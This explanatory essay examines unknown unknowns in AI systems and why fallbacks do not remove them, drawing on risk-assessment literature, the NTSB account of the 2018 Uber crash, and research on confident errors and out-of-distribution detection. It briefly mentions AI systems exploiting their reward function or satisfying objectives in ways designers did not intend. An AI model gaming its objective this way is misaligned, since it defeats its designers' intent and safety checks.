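# Unknown unknowns in AI systems: situations nobody anticipated, and why fallbacks do not remove them

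## What unknown unknowns are, and what a fallback is supposed to do

An unknown unknown is a situation or outcome that the people responsible for a system have not thought of, so none of their rules, tests or estimates refers to it. Engineers and defence planners used the phrase long before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence. It suits AI because driverless cars, chatbots and software agents work in settings that nobody can fully describe in advance. Their designers therefore write rules for the situations they can list and add a fallback for the rest, such as a safe stop, a refusal, an error value or a call to a human. A fallback is easy to add, but it is much harder to establish whether it will work in an unforeseen situation, because the designers had to build it without knowing what that situation would be.

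### The grid of knowns and unknowns

Risk analysts usually place unknown unknowns in a two-by-two grid. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) draw one for AI risks in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Its axes are awareness (whether the assessors know that the risk exists) and understanding (whether they know how it works). The examples below follow theirs.

| | Assessors are aware of the risk | Assessors are not aware of it |
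| --- | --- | --- |
| They understand it | Known known: a system exploits its reward function (the score that training pushes up) in an unintended but predictable way, and testers can reproduce this | Unknown known: an edge case that existing theory covers, but that slips through a blind spot in the tests |
| They do not understand it | Known unknown: a jump in capability that past trends lead assessors to expect, though they cannot tell what form it will take | Unknown unknown: a new kind of failure, arising from a combination of factors that nobody had put together |

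The last cell is hard to illustrate because any example someone can give in advance no longer belongs there, so the examples have to be past cases. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, cite the fatal crash of a Tesla in autonomous mode, which they trace to a combination of four ordinary conditions: a white truck, a brightly lit sky behind it, the truck's height, and its angle to the car. For this cell, Wisakanto and colleagues advise exploring failure modes, reassessing often, and leaving an ample margin in the risk estimate. This is less specific than their advice for the other three cells, which is hard to avoid.

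*Surveying Uncertainty Representation* (2025), a survey on software-controlled machines, uses a finer scale. Level 0 is complete knowledge. At level 1, people know that they lack some knowledge, and at level 2 they don't. At level 3, no available process could reveal the gap to them, and level 4 is uncertainty about the levels themselves. The difference between levels 2 and 3 matters for design because more testing may reveal the missing case at level 2, and the designers can then write a rule for it. At level 3, testing will not reveal the case, so they can only rely on a fallback.

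### Where the phrase came from

In 1955 the psychologists Joseph Luft and Harrington Ingham drew a grid of the same shape, the Johari window, to describe what people know about themselves. Bergquist lists its quadrants in *The New Johari Window #2*. Behaviour, feelings and motives can be open (known to oneself and to others), blind (known only to others), hidden (known only to oneself) or unknown to everybody.

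US defence contractors were talking about unknowns by the late 1960s, mostly in disputes about money. Poole (2013), in *Adapting to Flexible Response, 1960-1968*, an official Pentagon history, reports what Hudson Drake of the manufacturer North American Rockwell argued in connection with a 1968 industry study. Drake said a contractor could put a fairly precise price on the technical problems it already saw, but not on the "unanticipated unknowns", which he thought were more important. The C-5A transport aircraft, for instance, needed beryllium brakes after brakes of standard carbon or alloy steel proved inadequate. Every project that the industry association reviewed had needed substantial technical revision during engineering development. By 1969 the phrase "unknown unknowns" had reached a Senate hearing on defence spending, and people in the trade had shortened it to "unk-unk", according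 to a posting on a linguists' mailing list, *unknown unknowns*. An AI system's rule book is like a fixed-price contract in that somebody must settle its terms before the surprises occur.

The phrase "unknown unknowns" became famous on 12 February 2002, when a reporter asked Donald Rumsfeld, then US secretary of defense, for evidence that Iraq was willing to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. The reporter mentioned reports that no direct link existed. According to the transcript of CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), Rumsfeld answered with known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, and said that the last tend to be the difficult ones. Another reporter fairly objected that the question had been about evidence Rumsfeld knew of. The remark evaded the question about Iraq, but it applies rather well to testing, since a clean test record covers only what the testers thought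 to look for.

### Risk, uncertainty, and events nobody has listed

The economist Frank Knight drew a different distinction, which people often confuse with this one. Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) separates three ways of arriving at a probability. Some probabilities follow from general principles, like one in six for a die. Others come from counting, like the share of buildings of a certain type that burn down in a year. The rest are mere estimates, because the case is too unusual to belong to any class that one could count. For example, a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge the factory has no table of identical decisions to consult. Knight used "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot. Businesses can pool measurable risks, through insurance for example, until the combined outcome is almost certain.

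Knight's manufacturer still knows what might happen: the new capacity may sell or stand idle. Barth and Schreft (2025), in the Federal Reserve staff paper *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, use this knowledge of possible events to distinguish known unknowns from unknown unknowns. People facing a known unknown know the possible events but not their probabilities, while people facing an unknown unknown know neither. Barth and Schreft count both as Knightian uncertainty because neither comes with measurable odds, though they note that Knight implies, but never quite states, that the events are known. In probability theory, a designer who faces risk has a set of possible events, Ω, and a probability for each. A designer who faces a known unknown has only Ω, and an unknown unknown lies outside Ω as the designer wrote it down.

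The second gap is far worse for someone writing rules, because a rule must specify an event but not its probability. The engineers of a driverless taxi can write a rule to treat a broken traffic light showing red and green together as red, even if they have no idea how often that will happen. They can't write such a rule for an event outside Ω.

### Unknown to whom

An unknown unknown is always unknown to some particular person or group. Barth and Schreft report an example from Nassim Taleb, the essayist who popularised the term "black swan" for extreme events that nobody expects. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for many people, but not for those who planned them. Knight gives another example, in which two people bet on a draw from the same urn. One knows only that it holds red and black balls, and has to bet as though the chances were even. The other knows that there are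 three red balls for every black one, and bets accordingly.

Barth and Schreft want a definition that does not depend on the observer. They define a black swan as an event that overturns the common understanding of what is possible, even if somebody had imagined it beforehand. This suits a central bank, which has a whole financial system to protect, but it is less useful to someone designing a machine. A rule book contains only what its writers knew, so what other people knew does not help the machine. The blind quadrant of the Johari window is a better model here. A fire brigade knows that its hoses will lie across the street at a large fire, and a city's road department knows which junction it will rebuild next month. If neither has spoken to the designers of a self-driving car, both facts may be unknown unknowns for the car, even though the designers could have learned them by asking.

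Because what counts as an unknown unknown depends on whose knowledge is considered, designers can easily reduce part of the problem by asking more people. For the same reason, "nobody could have foreseen it" is a weak defence after an accident until someone has checked which people "nobody" refers to.

### Action paths and fallbacks

Surprises also come from inside the system. An action path is the sequence of steps that a system takes on one run, and it can be unanticipated even if the designers permitted every step. For example, an office agent with permission to read files, write drafts and send mail could read a file of passwords, paste it into a draft and send it to a customer. Checking every path is impractical. An agent with 50 permitted actions and runs of ten steps has 50¹⁰ possible paths, or about 98 million billion, and a computer that examined a billion of them every second would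 need about three years. Wisakanto and colleagues give this open-ended range of behavior as one reason why risk methods from nuclear power and aerospace must be adapted for AI. AI systems can generate failure paths that are missing from the standard diagrams of event sequences, for example by finding a way to satisfy their objective that the designers had not considered.

A fallback is what designers build a system to do when none of its ordinary rules applies or something goes wrong. For example, a delivery robot might stop and call its depot when it has no rule for the scene ahead. The trigger is the test that sets off the fallback, such as whether a confidence score is below 60%.

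Designers handle cases they have not listed in two ways. A catch-all is a category or rule that covers whatever the others leave out, such as the class "other" in a program that sorts images. A default error state is the condition or value a system adopts after any failure that has no handler of its own. For example, a thermostat program might record a temperature of zero whenever a reading fails for any reason. This is risky because zero is also a real temperature, so the part of the program that controls the boiler cannot distinguish a broken sensor from freezing conditions.

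Designers also have to decide what a system should let through until an error is fixed. A mail filter fails closed if it holds back every message when it crashes, and fails open if it delivers them all. Which is safer depends on the situation. An electronic door lock that fails closed in a power cut keeps burglars out, but it also traps people inside if there is a fire.

Traditional safety engineering relies heavily on one fallback, the responsible human operator. Rueß and Burton argue that AI systems undermine this fallback. For example, an automatic emergency brake has to act faster than any driver could, so there is no time to hand over control. They describe a substitute, sometimes called a Simplex architecture, with two channels of control. An AI channel normally has control, a simpler and well-understood channel stands by, and a monitor checks each action the AI channel proposes against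 a set of safety requirements. If the action would violate one, a switch gives control to the simpler channel. Engineers can build the monitor and the switch with conventional methods, which in effect takes the AI component off the safety-critical path. Rueß and Burton add that such reductionist designs suit only a rather small class of systems, those with some learned parts and little real autonomy.

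### Complete rules that know nothing new

Suppose a designer lists situations C₁ to Cₙ and writes a rule for each. Adding the rule "if none of C₁ to Cₙ holds, do A" guarantees, by logic alone, that every possible situation falls under some rule. But this catch-all rule establishes only that a situation is not on the list. It can't distinguish a plastic bag on the road from a child if neither is listed, so the same action A has to do for both. The designer must still choose A, and every choice carries an assumption about things nobody has identified. In the 2018 Uber crash, for example, the test car's software treated objects in its class "other" as stationary.

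A fallback action can be safe in every unanticipated situation only if some action is harmless in all of them. Stopping comes close, which is why it is a popular fallback, but a car that stops on a level crossing could be hit by a train.

The completeness is also fragile because it holds for situations as they are, while a machine applies its rules to situations as its sensors and software classify them. If an unfamiliar object looks enough like C₃, the software classifies it as C₃ and applies the rule for C₃ instead of the catch-all.

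A trigger can avoid some of these problems by responding to the danger that any strange situation would produce, rather than recognising the situation itself. A household circuit breaker trips when the current is too high, whether the cause is a faulty kettle or a mouse in the wiring. Rueß and Burton state the same idea formally for the emergency brake. Let S be the set of surroundings that engineers know to be safe. The brake is safe if using it from any state in S leads only to states in S, written EB(S) ⊆ S. Barth and Schreft reason similarly about finance, favouring buffers and backstops that help against any shock over attempts to predict the next one.

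This is the best case for fallbacks, and it explains why they prevent a great deal of harm. But it applies less well to a car than to a circuit breaker. A breaker measures the dangerous quantity directly, while a car has to infer from camera images and radar echoes whether it is still in S, and the engineers drew the boundary of S from the conditions they knew about. Rueß and Burton acknowledge that in an open setting no one can specify the desired behaviour for every set of conditions, and that the setting shifts over time. A trigger that responds to danger is still better than one that checks for listed causes, but its designers have to know how danger will appear in the sensor data.

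### Three conditions, and a sum

A fallback prevents harm in an unanticipated situation only if the situation triggers it, its action is harmless in that situation, and the system can carry out and sustain that action. If the system confidently misidentifies a strange object, the fallback isn't triggered. Stopping a car on a level crossing is harmful. A call for help achieves little if nobody answers in time, as when Waymo's driverless cars stood waiting for human confirmation during the 2025 San Francisco blackout.

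Some invented numbers show how the conditions combine. Let a system make 1,000,000 runs, of which 1,000 involve a situation that its designers did not anticipate. Of these, 900 trigger the fallback and 100 do not. Half of the missed runs do harm, which makes 50. Among the 900, the fallback fails in 5% of cases, either because its action is harmful there or because the system cannot carry it through. That makes another 45, and 95 harmful runs in all. In general, with U unanticipated runs, a share t that triggers the fallback, a share h of missed runs that do harm, and a share f of triggered runs in which the fallback fails and harm follows, the number of harmful runs is

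U × [(1 − t) × h + t × f].

| Design | Harm in missed runs | Harm after the fallback starts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fallback at all | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Fallback as described | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Same trigger, perfect action | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Trigger catches 950 of the 1,000 | 25 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| Fallback fails in 2.5% of cases | 50 | 22.5 | 72.5 |

The row without a fallback assumes that half of all unanticipated runs would do harm, the same rate as for the missed ones. On these numbers the fallback is well worth having, since it removes about four fifths of the harm. But even a perfect emergency action would leave 50 harmful runs, because the fallback never starts in those runs. Catching 50 more unanticipated situations prevents as much harm as halving the fallback's failure rate. The fallback helps only as long as f is smaller than h. If the emergency action is more dangerous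 than carrying on, a trigger that catches more situations increases the harm.

Setting the trigger low enough to catch nearly everything also causes false alarms in the other 999,000 runs. If it goes off wrongly in just 1% of them, there will be 9,990 false alarms against 900 real ones, and a human whom the system calls in will find nothing unusual about eleven times out of twelve. If one needless stop in 200 causes an accident, the false alarms will also add about 50 harmful runs, more than making the action perfect would prevent.

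The sum does not show how to get its numbers, which is the hardest part. Engineers can measure how often a trigger goes off on test cases, but somebody had to think of those cases, so they are at best stand-ins for situations that nobody thought of. The 100 missed runs are even harder to count, because a run that sets off no alarm and happens to do no harm gives engineers nothing to count. In Knight's terms, t, h and f are estimates of the third kind, made without a class of similar cases to base them on.

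## The 2018 Uber crash: objects classed as "other" were treated as stationary

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving car. The car's computer had logged how it classified her and where it predicted she would go, so investigators could work out which fallbacks had started and what each one did. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

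Uber's design had two fallbacks: the class "other" for objects the software could not identify, and a human operator in the driver's seat. The Volvo also came with an automatic emergency brake, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself.

### From detection to predicted path

The car's software detected objects with a laser scanner (lidar), radar and cameras, and tracked their position and speed. It classed each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", then assigned it a goal typical of that class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, got the goal of driving along that lane. The software then used the goal and the object's tracking history (the places where the sensors had already seen it) to predict one or more paths. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the car adjusted its speed or steering, or started its emergency procedure.

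"Other" was the catch-all class for objects the software could not identify. These objects were given no goal, which is reasonable, since the software had no basis for predicting where they were heading. But the last step still needed a path, so the software treated each object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. This works well for a cardboard box, but when the unidentified object is a person crossing the road, it gives a confident and wrong prediction of where they will be. Designers can attach a different action to such a class. In 2023, for example, a Cruise robotaxi braked for an object in its own catch-all class.

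The software made the problem worse by discarding an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's class. Calculating speed from movement requires at least two positions, so a newly reclassified object often counted as stationary, even if its new class was "vehicle" or "bicycle".

The discarded positions were the most useful information the car had. In the critique *Death By Uber 1*, the human-factors specialist Green estimates from the lane widths that Herzberg walked at an average of 6.3 feet (1.9 metres) per second. Software that simply extended her past movement could have predicted, without identifying her, that she would cross the car's lane.

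### Five and a half seconds

The log shows how these rules combined.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path or action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path yet; outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, because the history is gone |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
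| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the wheel |

None of these predictions has Herzberg walking across the road. The catch-all class explains only part of the error, since "vehicle" and "bicycle" were also wrong and led the software to assume that the object would follow its lane. When the software used the catch-all, it had correctly registered that it did not recognise the object. The harm came from then treating the object as stationary. For instance, 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object on its right, the side Herzberg was walking towards.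 That plan was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later.

### What the second of suppressed braking cost

Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second but got no alert when it began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. In effect the car failed open, since it kept going while the software checked.

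The log allows a rough estimate of the cost. At 1.2 seconds before impact the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and its recorded speeds put it about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. Stopping at 7 m/s² takes 19.3² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 27 metres, so the car could no longer have stopped in time. But if it had braked at that rate immediately, its speed at the point of impact would have been

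√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 m/s,

or about 17 mph. Braking equally hard after the one-second wait would have left it at about 37 mph. It actually hit Herzberg at 39 mph, with about five times the energy it would have had at 17.

That estimate overstates how much the car could have slowed, because it assumes full braking from the first instant. Uber capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³, so reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds, and only 1.2 seconds were left. Immediate braking under that cap would have cut the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph. After the one-second delay, the software would brake up to its limits only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. So removing the delay alone would have given the operator an earlier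 alert and slowed the car gently sooner, but it would not have triggered hard braking.

The car lost much more room to brake in the preceding seconds. When it first detected the pedestrian, it was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and a steady deceleration of 1.8 m/s², about a quarter of the emergency threshold, would have stopped it in time. Even 2.5 seconds before impact, when it was about 48 metres away, it could have stopped in about 42 metres within Uber's own limits. But the software was then predicting that a bicycle would travel along the next lane, so it did not brake.

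The Volvo's own emergency brake might have prevented the death. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, and its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, which favored the system, but closed-course tests by the British group Thatcham Research also found that a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably. Uber and Volvo had considered their systems incompatible because the radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands. These problems were real, but switching off Volvo's system removed a simple backup like those Rueß and Burton recommend, and Uber's own software lacked some of its abilities.

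### The operator as the second fallback

Because automatic braking was so restricted, Uber relied mainly on the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in an emergency. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. This fallback could have worked, but Vasquez had to notice the danger unaided, since the car's only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

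Video from inside the car shows Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The investigators found that her personal phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that her lawyers disputed that she was watching it. They said she was looking at a messaging program used by Uber employees on a work phone. If so, part of the distraction came from her job. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber.

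People are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, an effect researchers call automation complacency. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and on the night of the crash the car had prompted her to take over only once, for a few seconds. The industry already knew about the effect. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes a Google trial in 2013 in which employees who were supposed to supervise self-driving cars typed on their phones, curled their eyelashes and slept. Google ended the trial within weeks. As a car improves, its operator can therefore become a less reliable fallback, because they have fewer reasons to pay attention.

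Uber had also weakened the arrangement. Until autumn 2017, its test cars carried two people, one watching the road and the other recording events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which it said made the recording simpler. Some employees told Wired they had heard that the aim was to spread labour costs over more miles, but Uber denied that cost was a factor. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives urging them to bring back the second operator.

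Managers could have seen the problem on camera, but they seldom reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a video of Vasquez before the crash.

The agency nevertheless named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment, supervision and measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Green objects that blaming the operator contradicts the agency's analysis of complacency. Both findings can be true, since an attentive driver would probably have prevented the crash and Uber should have expected inattention. Green's objection is stronger as a point about design. At a random moment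 of that drive, there was about a one in three chance that the operator was looking down, and no one should rely on such a fallback to make up for suppressed brakes.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, so it should no longer have treated an unidentified object that had been moving as stationary. It could also predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second suppression, allowed emergency braking even when it could only soften an impact, and let braking build up at a maximum of 20 m/s³ instead of 5, so the car reaches full braking in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4.

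Uber now left the Volvo's emergency braking system on, after changing the frequency of its radars and working with Volvo on which braking command should take priority. It also put a second person back in the car, and a camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software and reported that it identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted her path, and started braking early enough to prevent the crash. This was Uber's own simulation of a case it already knew, and the software contained other improvements, so the result does not show how much any single change helped. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression, but only at speeds of up to 25 mph, which does not show whether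 the original worry about false alarms was justified at 45 mph.

### Was a pedestrian away from a crosswalk an unknown unknown?

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the final report, the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks, but it gave them no goal of crossing. It might still predict a crossing from their observed movement, provided it kept classifying them as pedestrians, which it never did with Herzberg. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* mistakenly reported that the software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk.

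People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross roads away from crosswalks. The company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators for this, and Vasquez and other operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The central strip at the site had a brick pattern that looked like a path and signs telling people not to cross, both clues that people might cross there. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a separate statement. On this evidence, the crossing was a known case that Uber had left to the operator instead of building it properly into the software.

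The interaction between the software's rules is a better candidate for an unknown unknown. Someone at Uber had presumably considered each rule on its own: treating unidentified objects as stationary, discarding an object's tracking history when its class changed, and delaying emergency braking by one second. The investigation does not establish whether anyone had considered how the rules would handle an object whose class kept changing for four seconds while it moved towards the car's lane. Uber could have found out by testing the software with any moving object whose class kept changing, without having to imagine Herzberg or her bicycle.

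## Experiments on models that are confidently wrong about unfamiliar inputs

At least some of the time, Uber's software classified what was in front of the car as "other", a class for objects it did not recognise. Many AI systems have no such class. Their designers rely on a confidence score, a number that the model computes along with each answer. A low score triggers the fallback, such as a call to a human mentor. This works for inputs that fall between two familiar classes, but not when the model gives a wrong answer with a high score, as it often does on unfamiliar inputs.

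### What a confidence threshold lets through

A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) computes a raw score zₖ for each class k. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into shares that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Under the threshold rule, the model answers with the class that has the largest share if that share is at least τ, a value the designers choose, such as 0.9. Otherwise it abstains, meaning it declines to answer or act.

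The sum in the formula covers only the classes in the training data. A classifier for cats and dogs therefore has to divide 100% between "cat" and "dog", even if the picture shows an aeroplane. If the aeroplane gets raw scores of 5 for "dog" and 1 for "cat", the softmax share for "dog" is about 98%. Raw scores of −5 and −9 would also give about 98%, because only the difference matters. The share measures how much better "dog" fits than "cat", so it can be high even when neither fits.

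Suppose a hypothetical classifier sorts 1,000 pictures and sends any that score below τ = 0.9 to a human. It answers 900 and gets 18 wrong. It would have got 40 of the other 100 wrong, so the fallback is useful, but users can't tell the 18 remaining errors from correct answers. Raising τ to 0.99 might leave 600 answers with 12 errors among them. The human would then have to check 400 pictures instead of 100 to catch six more errors.

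This would matter little if answers with a confidence score of 98% were right 98% of the time. Developers can check whether that is true on familiar data, but it may not be true on other data.

Machine-learning researchers also use "unknown unknowns" to mean wrong predictions made with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses the phrase this way, and calls wrong predictions made with low confidence "known unknowns". This differs from the usual meaning, which depends on what the designers have thought of rather than on the model's score, so "confident error" is a clearer name. In the paper's example, the training pictures show only black dogs and only white or brown cats, so the model learns to go by colour and confidently labels a white dog "cat". The designers know that white dogs exist, but they may not have noticed that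 the training data contains none, in which case the gap is an unknown unknown in both senses.

### Paying people to find confident errors

*Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) described a way of finding confident errors by paying strangers to look for them. Its example was a firm that uses a classifier to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Such a firm rarely learns of its mistakes because, unlike fraudulent charges, which cardholders report, hateful pages that the classifier has passed as harmless usually go unreported.

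Random checks are a very slow way to find hate speech that a classifier misses. Less than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech. If the classifier is right about 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, it misses hate speech on about 0.001 × 0.05 of all pages, or one in 20,000. An inspector who read 20,000 pages to find one of these would also find about 1,000 harmless pages falsely labeled as hate speech. Checking only the pages the classifier labeled with low confidence takes less work, but it finds the errors that a confidence threshold would have caught anyway.

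The researchers asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to submit pages that the classifier would get wrong. Workers earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents for each error that separate, trusted judges confirmed. At first, workers waited minutes or hours for a verdict, so they couldn't tell how well they were doing. The researchers then displayed the classifier's answer immediately. Workers responded by submitting easy-to-find errors, which were harmless pages that the classifier flagged as hateful. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. In the final design, the researchers ran separate tasks for harmless pages flagged as hateful and hateful pages that the classifier missed. They also tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence, so an error at nearly 100% confidence earned the full 50 cents and one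 at 75% earned less.

For comparison, student interns inspected a sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence. They found that the hate-speech classifier had misclassified 9% of these pages, compared with 27% of the pages the workers submitted. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. About a quarter of the errors the workers found were pages that the classifier had passed as harmless with 100% confidence, so no confidence threshold could have caught them.

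These percentages measure how well each search works; the classifiers erred far less often in ordinary use. In a follow-up test, the researchers trained a new model on the pages that the workers had found, and it learned to tell the offensive ones from the harmless ones fairly accurately, so the errors followed patterns. But the usual check and the paid search had found different kinds of errors. The new model did poorly on the errors from the students' sample, and a model trained on that sample did poorly on the pages the workers had found.

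The money paid workers for knowledge that the classifier's builders lacked. Attenberg and colleagues mention hatred of dwarves and of data miners as real examples of rare kinds of hate speech. If no worker thought of a particular kind, it would stay hidden, though this is less likely with a large and varied crowd.

### Letting an algorithm choose what to check

Lakkaraju and colleagues made people's job easier by having an algorithm pick the inputs to check, so that a person only supplies the correct label. The algorithm needs no access to the classifier's workings or training data. It considers only inputs that the classifier assigns to one chosen class, such as "cat", with a confidence above 65%.

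The algorithm first divides these inputs into groups, each with a short description such as a combination of image features. It favors groups whose members have similar features and similar classifier confidence, so if one member turns out to be a confident error, the others are more likely to be errors too.

It then has to decide which groups to sample, and treats this as a "multi-armed bandit" problem. The name comes from a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. Here each group is a machine, and each check yields a payoff of

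u = e − 0.2 × cost,

where e is 1 for a confident error and 0 otherwise, and the cost of a check lies between 0 and 1. At each step the algorithm picks the group with the largest value of ū + b. The first term, ū, is the group's average payoff so far. The second, b, is a bonus that is larger for groups with few checks, so that a couple of unlucky draws do not rule a group out for good.

Unlike slot machines, the groups run out of inputs, so the algorithm gives old payoffs less weight. The weight is the number of inputs left in the group now divided by the number left at the time of the check. If 90 pictures remained then and 45 remain now, the old payoff counts half as much.

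The researchers tested the method on film-review snippets, sentences labelled subjective or objective, Amazon reviews, and 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. For the pictures, they trained the classifier only on black dogs and on cats of other colours. The algorithm could check a fifth of the confident predictions. On the pictures, its payoff came closer to the best possible than the payoff from checking at random, checking the least confident predictions, or checking the inputs least like the training data, even though the last approach had access to the training data. The algorithm sampled white chihuahuas and brown dogs often and white cats less, which makes sense because the classifier had seen white cats in training.

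The method assumes that confident errors cluster and that the available features can describe the clusters. In three of the four datasets, the researchers made the first assumption more likely to hold by removing whole subgroups from the training data. The Amazon reviews are a more natural test, because the classifier learned from reviews of electronics and then judged reviews of books. A standard bandit algorithm did slightly better than the new one on these reviews, but only with a well-chosen value for a setting that the new one does not need.

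A more basic limit is that the algorithm can only search inputs that somebody has already collected. If those inputs include no white dogs, the algorithm can't find the error.

### When a detector cannot be learned

Both of these methods need people to check labels, so they suit audits better than live use. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag unfamiliar inputs as they arrive. A detector scores how much an input differs from the training data and compares the score with a threshold. Ideally, developers could train the detector on familiar examples alone, since they have no examples of what they haven't anticipated.

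Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, investigated when this is possible. They gave a longer treatment in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). Let Rᵢₙ be a detector's error rate on familiar inputs, including any it puts in the wrong familiar class, and let Rₒᵤₜ be the share of unfamiliar inputs that it accepts. If a share α of all inputs is unfamiliar, its overall error rate is

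R = (1 − α) × Rᵢₙ + α × Rₒᵤₜ.

Detection is learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best detector in its family as the number of familiar examples grows. The algorithm must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration, and for every α.

Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data is enough to make detection unlearnable. Suppose the familiar class is dogs, the unfamiliar one is wolves, and a tenth of the dog photos look just like a tenth of the wolf photos. A detector that accepts the ambiguous photos misses a tenth of the wolves, while one that rejects them turns away a tenth of the dogs. Accepting them is better if wolves are rare but worse if wolves are common. The training photos contain no wolves, so no algorithm can learn from them which to do. Fang and colleagues prove that if every combination of data is allowed, detection is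 unlearnable for any family of detectors in which at least two accept different inputs.

Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detection remains unlearnable if the family of detectors meets three conditions. Every input is rejected by at least one detector in the family, there is no limit on how many inputs a detector in the family can accept, and the family has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the family can split into accepted and rejected in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite one. This is normally what makes ordinary classification learnable, but it is an obstacle here because the border between familiar and unfamiliar inputs could have any shape, and a family of limited flexibility can't fit them all.

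Detection can be learnable in some cases. When familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap, detection with standard neural networks is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures technically meet this condition, but even with a single familiar class, the family of rules available to the network must contain almost every conceivable rule for accepting and rejecting inputs. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels, and the number of ways to divide them into accepted and rejected pictures is 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰.

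The most practical result applies when developers have a limited number of training distributions. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each distribution, the family of detectors contains a single detector that is close to the best available both on the familiar inputs and on every kind of unfamiliar input that might appear with them. This can hold if the unfamiliar pictures differ clearly from the familiar ones in subject and style. But developers would have to know that the pictures will differ in this way, and nobody can guarantee that for a situation they have not thought of.

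The theorems exclude a guarantee that covers every case. They leave open how often a particular detector fails.

### Detectors that answer a different question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested detectors built on classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Some of these detectors flag inputs for which the classifier has low confidence in its choice among familiar labels. Others flag inputs whose features, the internal numbers from which the classifier computes its answer, are far from those of the training data. Li and colleagues argue that neither method tests whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data.

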